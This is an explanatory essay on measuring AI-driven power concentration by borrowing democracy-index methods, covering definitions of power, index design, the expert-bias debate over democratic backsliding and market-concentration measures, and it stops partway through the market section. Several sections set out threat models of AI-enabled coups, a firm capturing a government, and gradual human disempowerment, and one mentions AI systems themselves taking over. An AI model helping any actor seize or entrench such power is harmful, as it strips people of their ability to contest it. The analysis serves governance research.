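# How to build valid indicators of AI-driven power concentration using the methods of democracy measurement

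## What AI-driven power concentration is, and how democracy is measured

AI-driven power concentration occurs when AI causes or enables a shift that lets one actor or a small group get what it wants despite resistance from others. This definition follows the sociologist Max Weber's account of power, as adapted in the essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The shift can happen inside a country, inside an industry or between states. It can be small, as when a ministry uses software to overrule its regional offices, or nearly total, as when a group can ignore every court, parliament and rival army.

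There are already some grounds for worry about the far end of that range. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes a small number of corporations and countries in control of most of the computing infrastructure, talent and datasets needed to develop frontier AI. But controlling these inputs doesn't guarantee getting one's way, and there is no agreed measure of whether AI is moving power into fewer hands, as a price index measures inflation, so people have to settle the question by argument. Few people work on the problem. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and fewer who do so full time.

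Political scientists once lacked indicators of democracy too. They have spent decades developing them, with mixed success, and their methods are the obvious place to start measuring AI-driven power concentration.

### What an instrument would have to catch

Most people picture AI-driven power concentration as a head of government using AI to take over the state. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) starts from the old rule that no dictator can rule alone. He needs police officers, censors and bureaucrats, and any of them may shirk or conspire. He could use AI to watch these subordinates more closely, or to replace them.

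A company could also gain this kind of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a few people might gain exclusive access to the AI capabilities that make a coup possible, and those people could be executives as easily as officials. A company can also capture a government less visibly than through a coup. In a scenario that Hadshar invents for illustration, a firm called Apex AI gains influence without any change in the law or use of soldiers. It wins three of the nine seats on a US government council for AI and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models forecast a collapse, and the proposal fails.

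A country or company with a monopoly on the best AI could also grow faster than everyone else for so long that it ends up with more than 99% of resources. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world," and thinks several complications make it less likely than simple arithmetic would make it seem. Countries and companies are all far from that share today, since by her figures no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

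Finally, most people might lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and that this need fades as machines become more competitive than people. Hadshar adds that a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less self-interested reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Elections might continue but have little effect. This case fits the definition awkwardly because, in its purest form, no small group of people need hold the influence that everyone else has lost. It still belongs on the list because its early stages could look much like the other three cases from the outside.

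Real events would probably combine these dynamics. Wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. She also lists forces that work against concentration, such as other developers catching up with the leader, or competition that keeps strong models available to ordinary consumers. Indicators can help settle the experts' disagreement only if they can register decreases in concentration as well as increases.

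### One author's odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published pseudonymously by the research organisation Forethought on 26 November 2026, estimates the probabilities of different routes to such concentration. It gives odds of roughly 23% that control of the future will fall to a group of fewer than 25 people. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It therefore excludes every future in which the AI systems themselves take over. The author gives wide ranges and acknowledges that they come from gut estimates combined with a simple model that uses more gut estimates as inputs.

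More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) focuses more on the company route. Cotra argues that the leading developer could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development, but notes that the top few companies are currently within months of one another.

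Nobody can check a number like 23% against a track record, so it would be a mistake to rely on it. The breakdown is more useful than the total. If the breakdown is even roughly right, a measure based on company market shares would cover the smaller part of the problem, while a measure that graded only governments would miss the company routes entirely. Both could miss the alliance between a president and a laboratory, because the evidence for it is in contracts and appointments that may not appear in either partner's own record.

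The 23% is also a forecast of where power concentration ends up, whereas an index would measure where it stands this year. Index readings over several years might give someone good reason to raise or lower the 23%.

### The main democracy indices

A democracy index is a score, or a small set of scores, that grades countries by how democratic they are, usually for every year. Scholars use these scores to study what makes democracies rise and fail. Governments use similar judgements to direct billions of dollars in foreign aid, according to *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares more than a dozen indices. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues run one of them, so they are criticising competitors, but they concede that some of the same faults may apply to their own work.

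Freedom House, an American advocacy organisation, has ratings going back to 1972. Raymond Gastil initially produced them alone, and in the 1970s and 1980s they relied heavily on sources such as the *New York Times*, which covered some countries more closely than others. Freedom House later adopted a process in which an analyst proposes a country's scores, regional meetings of analysts, outside experts and staff review them, and a final review compares the regions. As of 2017, it did not report how much scores changed during this process.

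Polity is an academic dataset that goes back to 1800. Its own coders judge six aspects of a country's political system, covering how it chooses its leaders, how people compete for political influence, and what constrains the executive.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, instead relies on many specialists, called expert coders, who independently answer narrow questions by rating a country on a fixed scale. The project had about 2,500 expert coders in 2017. A statistical model combines their answers and attaches a margin of uncertainty. Using many coders makes it harder to compare countries. If one person rates both India and Afghanistan, a 4 means the same thing in each, but if different people rate them, the model has to estimate whether one expert's 4 is another's 3, which Coppedge and colleagues call "a fraught process".

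International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, mostly uses data that others have gathered. Skaaning and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, describe how it groups these data under four headings: representation, rights, rule of law and participation. They refuse to combine the four into one number, which they dismiss as a "mash-up".

| Project | Who supplies the ratings | Raw material | Result | Years |
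|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (2017) | Analysts, whose scores a panel then reviews | 10 questions on political rights, 15 on civil liberties | Two scores, each from 1 to 7 | From 1972 |
| Polity (2017) | In-house coders | 6 indicators | One score from −10 to 10 | From 1800 |
| V-Dem (2017) | About five independent experts per question, plus factual data | About 400 indicators | Many indices, with uncertainty | From 1900 |
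| International IDEA (2026) | Other projects' datasets | 155 indicators for 174 countries | Four main scores, no overall one; uncertainty for nearly all indices | 1975–2025 |

### Five terms

An *indicator* is a single observable fact or judgement used as evidence of something that cannot be observed directly. For example, voter turnout is an indicator of political participation. A *component* is a distinct part of the concept, such as checks on the executive, and usually takes several indicators to measure. Indicators of checks on the executive could include whether the legislature has recently rejected a government bill and whether ministers obey court rulings they dislike. An *index* is a single score that combines components, such as Polity's score from −10 to 10.

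*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Polity scores the United States as fully democratic throughout the twentieth century and for much of the nineteenth, even though women, most Black Americans and many poor people could not vote for long stretches of that time. The scores may be a fair measure of competition among those who were allowed to compete, but they omit the right to vote, which is a large part of rule by the people.

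*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent measurement gives the same score. When Coppedge and colleagues wrote, Polity had tested its reliability for only one year, 1999, and its coders had needed a lot of hands-on training to reach an acceptable standard. Coders working only from the manual might well have given different scores.

Reliability and validity are easy to confuse, but a measure can give consistent results without capturing the concept it is meant to measure. If a one-party state reports turnout of 99%, any number of clerks could recount the ballots and get the same figure, but it would still be very poor evidence of popular control. Measures of AI-driven power can have the same problem. Two auditors could agree exactly on how many advanced chips a company owns without learning whether the company can defy its government.

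Agreement between indices can mislead too. Polity's scores and Freedom House's political rights scores have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but this falls to 0.63 when countries with Freedom House's top two scores are excluded. Much of the agreement comes from clear democracies such as Sweden and Canada, and it is weaker among the in-between countries that people most want to know about. Indices of AI-driven power concentration would probably have the same problem. It would be obvious without an index if 25 people ran the world, but intermediate levels of concentration, when something can still be done, are harder to measure.

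How researchers measure democracy can change what they conclude. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that a country's income had no association with transitions to democracy. According to Coppedge and colleagues, Zachary Elkins then showed that this result depended on a yes-or-no measure of democracy, and that the association came back with graded scores.

### How far the likeness goes

Democracy is a good model for measuring AI-driven power concentration partly because it is also hard to measure. People who agree that Switzerland is a democracy and North Korea is not still disagree about what the word means. For instance, the Economist Intelligence Unit lowers a country's score for compulsory voting because it limits individual freedom, while others would raise the score because more people take part. People could disagree in the same way about whether power over AI becomes more or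 less concentrated when a government seizes control of a laboratory to stop its chief executive from becoming too powerful. More data will not settle that disagreement, so whoever builds an indicator has to decide what the concept includes and defend the decision.

Democracy and AI-driven power concentration are also both partly hidden. No public record shows whether a judge would dare to rule against a president, so every democracy index relies partly on judgement. More may be hidden in AI, since companies already use some models they have not released. Both subjects also have many parts, which may not change together. A country can hold cleaner elections while its press gets weaker, and more companies might build frontier models in the same year that one of them becomes indispensable to the army.

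Democracy indices are a limited model for measuring AI-driven power concentration because they score each country separately, based on its internal politics. They don't score companies, even those with customers on every continent. They also wouldn't show one state gaining power over the others, since that state could have fair elections and independent courts while every other government lost the ability to refuse its demands. An index for AI would need to score companies and relations between states.

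Another weakness is that annual scores suit institutions that change over years. If the leading AI companies are only months apart, as Cotra reports, one of them could gain a decisive lead and begin to use it between two editions of a yearly index.

The lack of past cases is harder to fix. Polity covers more than 180 countries and two centuries, including many coups and collapsed democracies, so specialists can test its scores against histories they know well. Scholars of Central America did this for five countries and alleged major errors in Polity and one other dataset. Nobody can run that check on extreme AI-driven concentration, because it has never happened. Whoever builds the index will have to test it on cases that only partly resemble it, such as ordinary coups, elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their power, and companies that came to dominate a market.

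## Defining what the index should measure

Anyone building an index has to decide what it should measure before choosing data. In *Measuring Democratic Governance*, a chapter in a World Bank book, Munck (2005) lists the tasks in order: define the concept, choose indicators, build scales for them, and pick a rule for combining them. He thought scholars of democracy were still doing the first task badly. They wrote about democratic quality, good governance, the rule of law and several similar ideas without clearly distinguishing them, and datasets that supposedly measured the same thing could describe the world quite differently.

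*Issues in Measuring Political Regimes* (Schneider, 2010) distinguishes between background and systematised concepts. A background concept is the loose idea, with all the meanings people attach to it. A systematised concept is the precise version a researcher commits to before choosing indicators and assigning scores. An index of AI-driven power concentration needs a systematised concept, but public arguments about AI and power mostly use the background one.

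### What counts as power

Weber defined power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl instead proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose an AI company lobbies for a law and parliament passes it. By Dahl's definition, the company showed power only if parliament would otherwise have voted differently, so a researcher has to estimate how parliament would have voted without the lobbying.

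Weber's definition of power suits AI better than Dahl's, because AI may let a ruler do without people rather than make them obey. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd and the ruler sends drones instead, he has carried out his will without getting the soldiers to do anything. Dahl's test would show this only as a fall in the soldiers' power over the ruler.

Both definitions are easiest to apply to open contests, but an actor can also use power to prevent a contest from starting. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that an actor can keep a question off the agenda. Steven Lukes added that an actor can shape what other people want, so that they see nothing to resist. A company whose chatbot most voters consult could shape what they want without overruling anyone.

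Holding resources is also different from having power. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But the US government can still bar NVIDIA from selling its best chips to certain countries.

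Being able to use a resource is also different from using it. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index limited to "episodic" power, meaning power that someone exercises. An advantage is that exercised power tends to leave evidence, such as a cancelled contract or a blocked law. But the most powerful actors may rarely need to act. If every minister knows that a cloud company could shut down the tax office's computers, the company may never have to threaten to do so, and an index of exercised power would not register this power until the first shutdown. An index meant to give warning should therefore grade ability. It can use past exercises of power as evidence of ability, and resources as weaker evidence.

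Some philosophers would object that people will never agree on a definition of power, so any index of it is arbitrary. Munck, Møller and Skaaning, in *Conceptualization and Measurement*, answer the same objection about democracy by pointing out that work by Joseph Schumpeter and Dahl led to wide agreement on a core meaning. They argue that measurement need not wait for every dispute to end. Borst (2010), in *Relative Non-Elite Power*, gives this agreement less weight because he thinks researchers cite Schumpeter and Dahl mostly out of conformity. He also notes that a definition based on competitive elections would not count the Athenian practice of filling offices by lot as democratic.

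There is no consensus definition of AI-driven power concentration, not even a disputed one. Researchers who build an index can at least release the data for each component, so that people who reject their definition can recombine the components.

### Whose power

Borst prefers the sociologist Kenneth Bollen's 1980 definition, under which a system is more democratic when its elite has less political power and everyone else has more. The definition describes a relation between two groups, so it can apply to a company, a church or the whole world as easily as to a country. It also has natural end-points, where the elite holds all the power or none. A dispersal score, which runs from 0 (power in one set of hands) to 1 (power widely spread), has both advantages. In practice, though, Bollen mostly measured elections and political liberties, which he conceded were only an indirect gauge. A general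 definition is of limited use if the available data all concern one kind of institution.

Bollen's definition would also miss some of what people fear from AI. If a president uses AI to sideline the generals, ministers and judges, power passes from a few hundred people to one. Because the president and the people sidelined all belonged to the elite, the balance of power between elite and non-elite might hardly change. An index therefore has to cover offices within a government as well as the government as a whole.

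A company's power can depend on which actor it is dealing with. A cloud provider might be able to dictate terms to a university and a small foreign government but have to obey the government of the country where it is headquartered. A single score for the company would average these relations and describe none of them. Scoring each relation separately is more accurate, but the work grows quickly because *n* actors have *n*(*n* − 1) relations, counting A's power over B separately from B's power over A. With 20 actors, there are 380. A practical index could score institutions within each country and add a short list of relations between actors, starting with those between the leading AI companies and their home governments.

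*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It does so because AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and coordinates logistics with little human involvement. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. The paper traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical.

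Recording an AI system as the holder of power could hide the people responsible. If a bank's model refuses loans, the bank chose the model and can replace it, so the power belongs in the bank's record. It makes more sense to name whoever can change a system or switch it off as the holder. In some cases, nobody may be able to do either. Coders should record those cases separately, because they are evidence that people are losing influence without any small group gaining it.

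### When concentration is AI-driven

Suppose a government dismisses its election commission in the same year that it buys an AI surveillance system. Power has become more concentrated, whatever the cause. AI drove the change if the government would not have dared to make it without the system, but well-informed people could disagree about that for years.

The index should measure concentration of power whether or not AI produced it. Counting only the concentration that AI produced would build the cause into the score, and democracy researchers have made a similar mistake. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, criticise two well-known ratings for treating possible causes of democracy as parts of it. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, from a German foundation, includes the stability of democratic institutions and social integration, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's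 index includes political culture. These may help a democracy to survive, but a country could have trusting citizens and no free elections. Anyone who used the Economist's index to test whether a supportive culture goes with democracy would be partly comparing culture with itself.

Bollen had complained earlier about an index that mixed democracy with stability, because nobody could tell which of the two explained a result. *Chasing the Wind*, a study of Philippine democracy, quotes his advice: "Distinct concepts should be treated distinctly."

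The index should keep two records. One shows how widely power is dispersed each year, whatever the cause. The other gives a judgement about AI's part in any change, such as "none", "contributing" or "decisive", along with the evidence and the coder's confidence. Coders can then be sure that a legislature has lost its powers while remaining unsure whether AI played a part. An index that rose only when AI caused concentration could not be used to test whether AI causes concentration, because every rise would already assume that it does. It would also have no baseline, since every score before AI would be blank. Governments need both records because restricting access to AI models will do little about a power grab that relied on bribery.

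### Four ways to get the concept wrong

Munck and Jay Verkuilen set out tests for definitions of democracy in 2002, and Møller and Skaaning include them among their own criteria. A definition should not have too many or too few attributes, and its parts should not overlap (redundancy) or sit under the wrong heading (conflation). All four mistakes would be easy to make when defining AI-driven power concentration.

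An index with too many attributes might include job losses, deepfakes, biased hiring software and the carbon emissions of data centres. These may be serious problems, but a country could then improve its score by cutting data centre emissions while its president took over the courts. An index with too few attributes might measure only who owns advanced chips. It would show no change if a president seized control of every company that owns such chips without any change in ownership.

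Redundant components give extra weight to the resource they share. For example, advanced chips, data-centre capacity and the computing power available for training largely measure the same resource. If an index listed them as three components, an average would count computing three times, but would count another component, such as the courts, only once.

Conflation is harder to spot because each item may look reasonable on its own. For example, a component called "checks on the executive" might include the number of competing AI companies. Competition can limit what any one company does, but it doesn't enable a judge to stop a president. If two new AI companies opened in the same year that the supreme court lost its independence, the component's score might not change.

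Munck and colleagues say that a concept's attributes should ideally be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that they don't overlap and together cover everything in the concept. In practice, this means leaving a lot out. In *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, the Portuguese version of a 2003 paper, Munck and Verkuilen (2016) explain how they chose four attributes for an index of electoral democracy in Latin America: who may vote, whether the voting is clean, whether voters have a free choice of parties and candidates, and whether elections fill the main offices. They left out turnout because it partly reflects what citizens choose to do, and they wanted to measure rights that the state guarantees. They also left out whether a country has a presidential or parliamentary system, since neither is clearly more democratic.

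The share of people who use AI chatbots is a lot like voter turnout. It depends on people's choices, and a country where everyone uses AI might rely on one company's model. State ownership of AI companies is more like the choice between a presidential and a parliamentary system, because it could restrain a chief executive or strengthen a head of government. Both facts might be worth collecting, but neither should raise or lower a dispersal score by itself.

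### A three-part definition of the extreme case

The far end of the scale is extreme AI-driven power concentration, which Stead and Hobbs define in three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

They describe several routes to acquisition. An actor might gain exclusive access to the best models by building a lead gradually, by pulling ahead suddenly when AI begins to improve itself, or by seizing or hacking someone else's systems. It might control the chips and data centres. Or it might get more out of AI than others do, as when a government combines ordinary surveillance software with a large security service.

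Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (affecting what people know and believe). Stead and Hobbs list five mechanisms of entrenchment. Leaders may no longer need a coalition of generals, officials or senior executives. Ordinary people may lose the bargaining power that came from their work and military service. A lead in AI may reinforce itself until rivals cannot catch up. Values built into AI systems may outlast a leader whose death would once have brought change. And a society may come to depend on AI systems too heavily to abandon them.

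The definition usefully distinguishes a rich company from one that dominates people, and temporary domination from permanent domination, but it has gaps as a basis for scores. It describes an end state, so it provides no way to grade the long period before it. "Severely" has no threshold, and it is unclear whether "a majority of people" can mean a majority in one country or only a majority of the world. Scoring entrenchment partly requires prediction, because the strongest evidence that a takeover is irreversible comes only after people have tried to reverse it and failed.

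The definition also makes AI's role part of the concept. A dictator who took power with tanks in the 1990s might now use AI to make himself impossible to remove. He would fail the first part of the definition if it were read literally, because AI didn't enable him to acquire power. Stead and Hobbs might reply that AI has given him additional power, but a coder would need a rule for such cases. Some of the mechanisms also overlap. Disempowerment includes the loss of income from work, and entrenchment includes the loss of bargaining power from work. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that their categories are not necessarily exclusive. This overlap does little harm in a map of possible scenarios, but an index would count the same change twice.

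### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues start from relations between two actors. They describe A's power over B as a vector, or ordered list, with six entries, most of which they take from Dahl:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Take a government as A and an AI company as B. The bases are what the government can draw on, such as its budget and its authority to make laws. The means are the ways it uses them, such as passing a law or cancelling a contract. The scope is the set of company actions that it can influence, which might include releasing a model but not appointing the board. The degree is how much it can change the probability of each of those actions. For an action *s*, this could be written:

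degree(*s*) = P(B does *s* if A intervenes) − P(B does *s* if A does not)

If the company has a 20% chance of delaying a model's release when left alone and a 70% chance under government pressure, the degree is 0.5. The degree is the most informative entry and the hardest to fill in, because we can test only one of the two probabilities in any given case.

The cost to A is the government's cost of exerting its influence. The cost to B is less clear, because Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as B's cost of complying and in another as B's cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing makes A stronger, while a high cost of complying gives B a reason to resist, so coders would need to know which one to record.

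The proposal starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. There are 12 relations between them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the technology sector might be split into ten actors, which would raise the number of relations to 156. Even with only one action per relation, the index would then have 936 entries.

They refuse to reduce all this to a single total for each actor. They argue that power is a relation, so one number for a technology company's power over everybody would be futile, and that the entries may not be comparable with one another. They would instead publish a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each relation and a written report. They also don't want every disparity to fall to zero, because they think governments should have more power than companies to make rules.

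The four groups are too broad to catch some of the most serious cases. "Government" contains both the president and the judge who might stop him, so a president's seizure of power from the courts would happen inside one group. The groups would hide one country's domination of another for the same reason. Splitting them would fix this but would add many more relations to score. The vector also has no entry for entrenchment, so it could show two companies with equal power over a government this year even if the government could replace one of them in a month and the other not at all.

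Kim and colleagues also provisionally judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. Their evidence is falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, all of which are changes in the bases of power. Yet they warn against reducing power to resources. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as well spread power to universities and small companies.

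The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues follow a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which divides the building of an index into ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Estimate missing values.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how far the result depends on uncertain data and choices.
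8. Return to the data to see what is driving the scores.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results.

Their paper focuses on the first step. They propose settling much of the remaining design through the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer repeated rounds of questions.

### Three invented countries

A small example with three invented countries, A, B and C, and five components helps show how later choices affect a result. Each component has a dispersal score from 0 to 1, and the concentration score is 1 minus the dispersal score.

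| Component | What a high score means | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can remove their leaders | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Checks on the executive | Courts and the legislature can stop the government | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Access to advanced AI | Many independent groups can use the best models | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Need for human cooperation | Leaders depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
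| Independent information | People can learn things that the powerful would rather hide | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Møller and Skaaning might object that access to advanced AI is a cause of power and not a part of it. The list includes access on the assumption that groups without good AI will increasingly be unable to resist groups that have it, and anyone who rejects that assumption should remove access from the index. The example leaves out power between countries and the power of companies outside their home country.

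Subtracting dispersal from 1 also hides who holds power. Schneider warns against treating authoritarian government as merely the absence of democracy, because authoritarian governments differ in who rules and how. Concentrated power varies in the same way. B's score of 0.1 could describe a country whose president commands an automated police force, or one where a single company runs most of the machinery of government. An index should therefore list the holder of power next to the score.

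Country A scores well on all five components. Country C is mediocre on all five. Its elections are competitive but unfair, its courts sometimes stand up to the government, and its leaders could manage without some of their officials but not most of them. Country B scores higher than A on four of the five. Its citizens can vote, sue the government and read a free press. But if B's leaders lost an election and refused to leave office, they could keep governing even if most of the army and civil service quit.

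## Choosing between countable facts and expert judgement

To give a score like country B's 0.9 for elections, a researcher can count something, such as how often ruling parties lose, or ask people who know the country for their judgement. Most democracy indices use both methods, and the balance between them can change the result.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote in a presidential election meets this standard. V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair, all things considered, depends on expert judgement, because experts have to decide for themselves what makes an election "fundamentally flawed".

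Countable facts are usually easy to check, but they often fail to capture the concept being measured. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately silly indicator that counts a country as democratic if it has "democratic" in its name. Everyone would code it identically, but North Korea would count as democratic. Experts can assess things that can't be counted, but they may be biased, and their standards may change.

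### Has the world become less democratic?

V-Dem claimed in its 2023 report that democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1986 level. That figure weights countries by population, so it depends heavily on India and China, and the unweighted decline is much smaller. Little and Meng pointed out that claims of decline relied mostly on expert ratings, and they looked for the same decline in countable facts.

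"Measuring Democratic Backsliding" argues that leaders who ban opposition parties or take over the media usually want to stay in office, so if many of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But the rate at which ruling parties lose rose between 1980 and 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. Winners' shares of votes and legislative seats have, if anything, fallen. Leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000 but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

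Little and Meng averaged 12 of their indicators into an index. It kept rising slowly after 2000, while the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores fell modestly in the 2010s. They considered that leaders might have turned to subtler methods that the indicators don't measure, or that experts might have become harsher. News coverage of democratic decline had grown sharply, and an expert who keeps reading about decline in Hungary might start to see it at home. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. If all the experts became harsher together, the scores would fall even if democracy had not declined. Little and Meng thought harsher experts probably explained at least part of the gap, though they could not rule out that leaders had turned to subtler methods.

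### The reply from V-Dem

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom run V-Dem, replied that the 12 indicators cover too little of democracy. Elected leaders have recently done most of their damage between elections, by weakening courts, the press and civic groups, which the indicators barely measure. Some of the indicators are also ambiguous. Ecuador abolished term limits so that Rafael Correa could seek a third term, but Turkey adopted them under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as part of an effort to centralise power.

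The index also gave some absurd scores. China got a perfect 1.00 every year from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. V-Dem's electoral index gave China 0.10 that year. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and a country could easily get full marks on all four. Turkey's highest score, 0.95, came in 1980, the year of a military coup.

Little and Meng had warned that their index only summarised global trends, and they repeated this in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), their reply to critics. The warning addresses the China example but not the missing data. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the yearly country records lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps were more common where V-Dem recorded a decline. Gaps of that kind will tend to make a global average understate the decline. Little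 and Meng replied that many gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections, and took this as a reason to study democracies separately. Their original paper had done so and found that ruling parties in democracies were still losing elections about as often as they had 15 years earlier.

Knutsen and colleagues also argued that supposedly objective data contain hidden judgements. In the elections dataset that supplied several of the 12 indicators, two coders of the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% on the item with the least agreement. Little and Meng responded that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, and that its statistical model treats only the expert-coded ones as uncertain. The distinction is a matter of degree, but recording a vote share leaves much less room for opinion than judging whether an election was fair.

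### Did the experts become harsher?

Knutsen and colleagues used V-Dem's own records to test whether general pessimism among experts was lowering the scores. If it were, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Ratings of free expression and civil society fell more often than ratings of how elections were run. This is decent evidence against uniform pessimism, although pessimism might affect some questions more than others.

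V-Dem also lets experts revise their old ratings, and experts who had become more pessimistic might have lowered theirs. Fewer than 1.4% changed any rating from 2019 onwards, and their revisions showed no consistent shift towards pessimism. This test is weaker because an expert with higher standards could apply them to this year's rating and leave the rating for 2005 alone.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, compared facts and judgements directly. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each index's scores from 26 observable facts, mostly about elections, using only years before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic backsliding. They then used the model to predict later scores from the facts alone. These predictions estimate what each index would have shown if experts had kept translating facts into scores as they did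 in the twentieth century.

| Average score across 167 countries (0 to 1) | Peak since 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, actual | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 |
| V-Dem, predicted from facts | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

The facts alone therefore show a small decline that began later than the one in V-Dem's scores. This decline is within the margin of error, and Weitzel and colleagues suggest "stasis" as a better headline than backsliding. Freedom House's scores drifted much further from the facts. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some of its questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, so changes in procedure may explain more of the drift than a change in mood does. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's contribution to the debate, Yana Gorokhovskaia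 instead attributes the disagreement with Little and Meng to Freedom House's wider range of indicators.

V-Dem researchers later tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide makes experts more negative about their own country. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. Those asked about the world first were more negative about their own country, but only by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. They were also more negative about trends in their country's restaurants, by a statistically significant 0.08.

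The experiment is somewhat reassuring, but changing the order of two questions is a weaker influence than years of alarming headlines. Marquardt and colleagues also estimate how experts' ratings would differ if the experts were as optimistic about the world as they are now pessimistic. The average change in ratings since 2012 would be about +0.04, compared with −0.03 for the actual experts. They consider this difference minor, and it is small next to the differences between countries. But V-Dem's average fell by less than 0.04 between 2012 and 2022, so a bias of that size could account for most of the decline. Experts may be pessimistic about the world because they see decline at home, so the estimate doesn't show that such a bias exists.

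Nobody in the exchange disputed that elections have stayed about as competitive as before, or that some countries have become less democratic. They did not show that experts had become harsher, and no test so far could rule it out. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) found no signs of bias in 19 waves of surveys on American democracy, but they too say they could not test the idea directly. Little and Meng's best question also remains open. If leaders have weakened courts and the press, why aren't they staying in power longer? Voters may be punishing them for it.

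Election results would be a poor warning of AI-driven power concentration. Ruling parties could lose elections as often in a country at risk as in a safe one, until one of them refused to leave office. Weitzel and colleagues' method would also be hard to copy, because it needs data from a period before experts became alarmed, and many AI experts are already alarmed. The best substitute is to start collecting a fixed set of facts now, so researchers can later check whether expert ratings have drifted away from them.

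### Measuring concentration in AI markets

Market share is one of the easiest facts about AI to count. Economists usually summarise it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If three companies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to 0. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so the HHI would fall to 3,400 if the largest of the three lost ten percentage points to the smallest. Competition authorities apply cut-offs on this scale when they review mergers.

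Some researchers write market shares as fractions instead of percentages, which turns an index of 3,800 into 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 companies of equal size.

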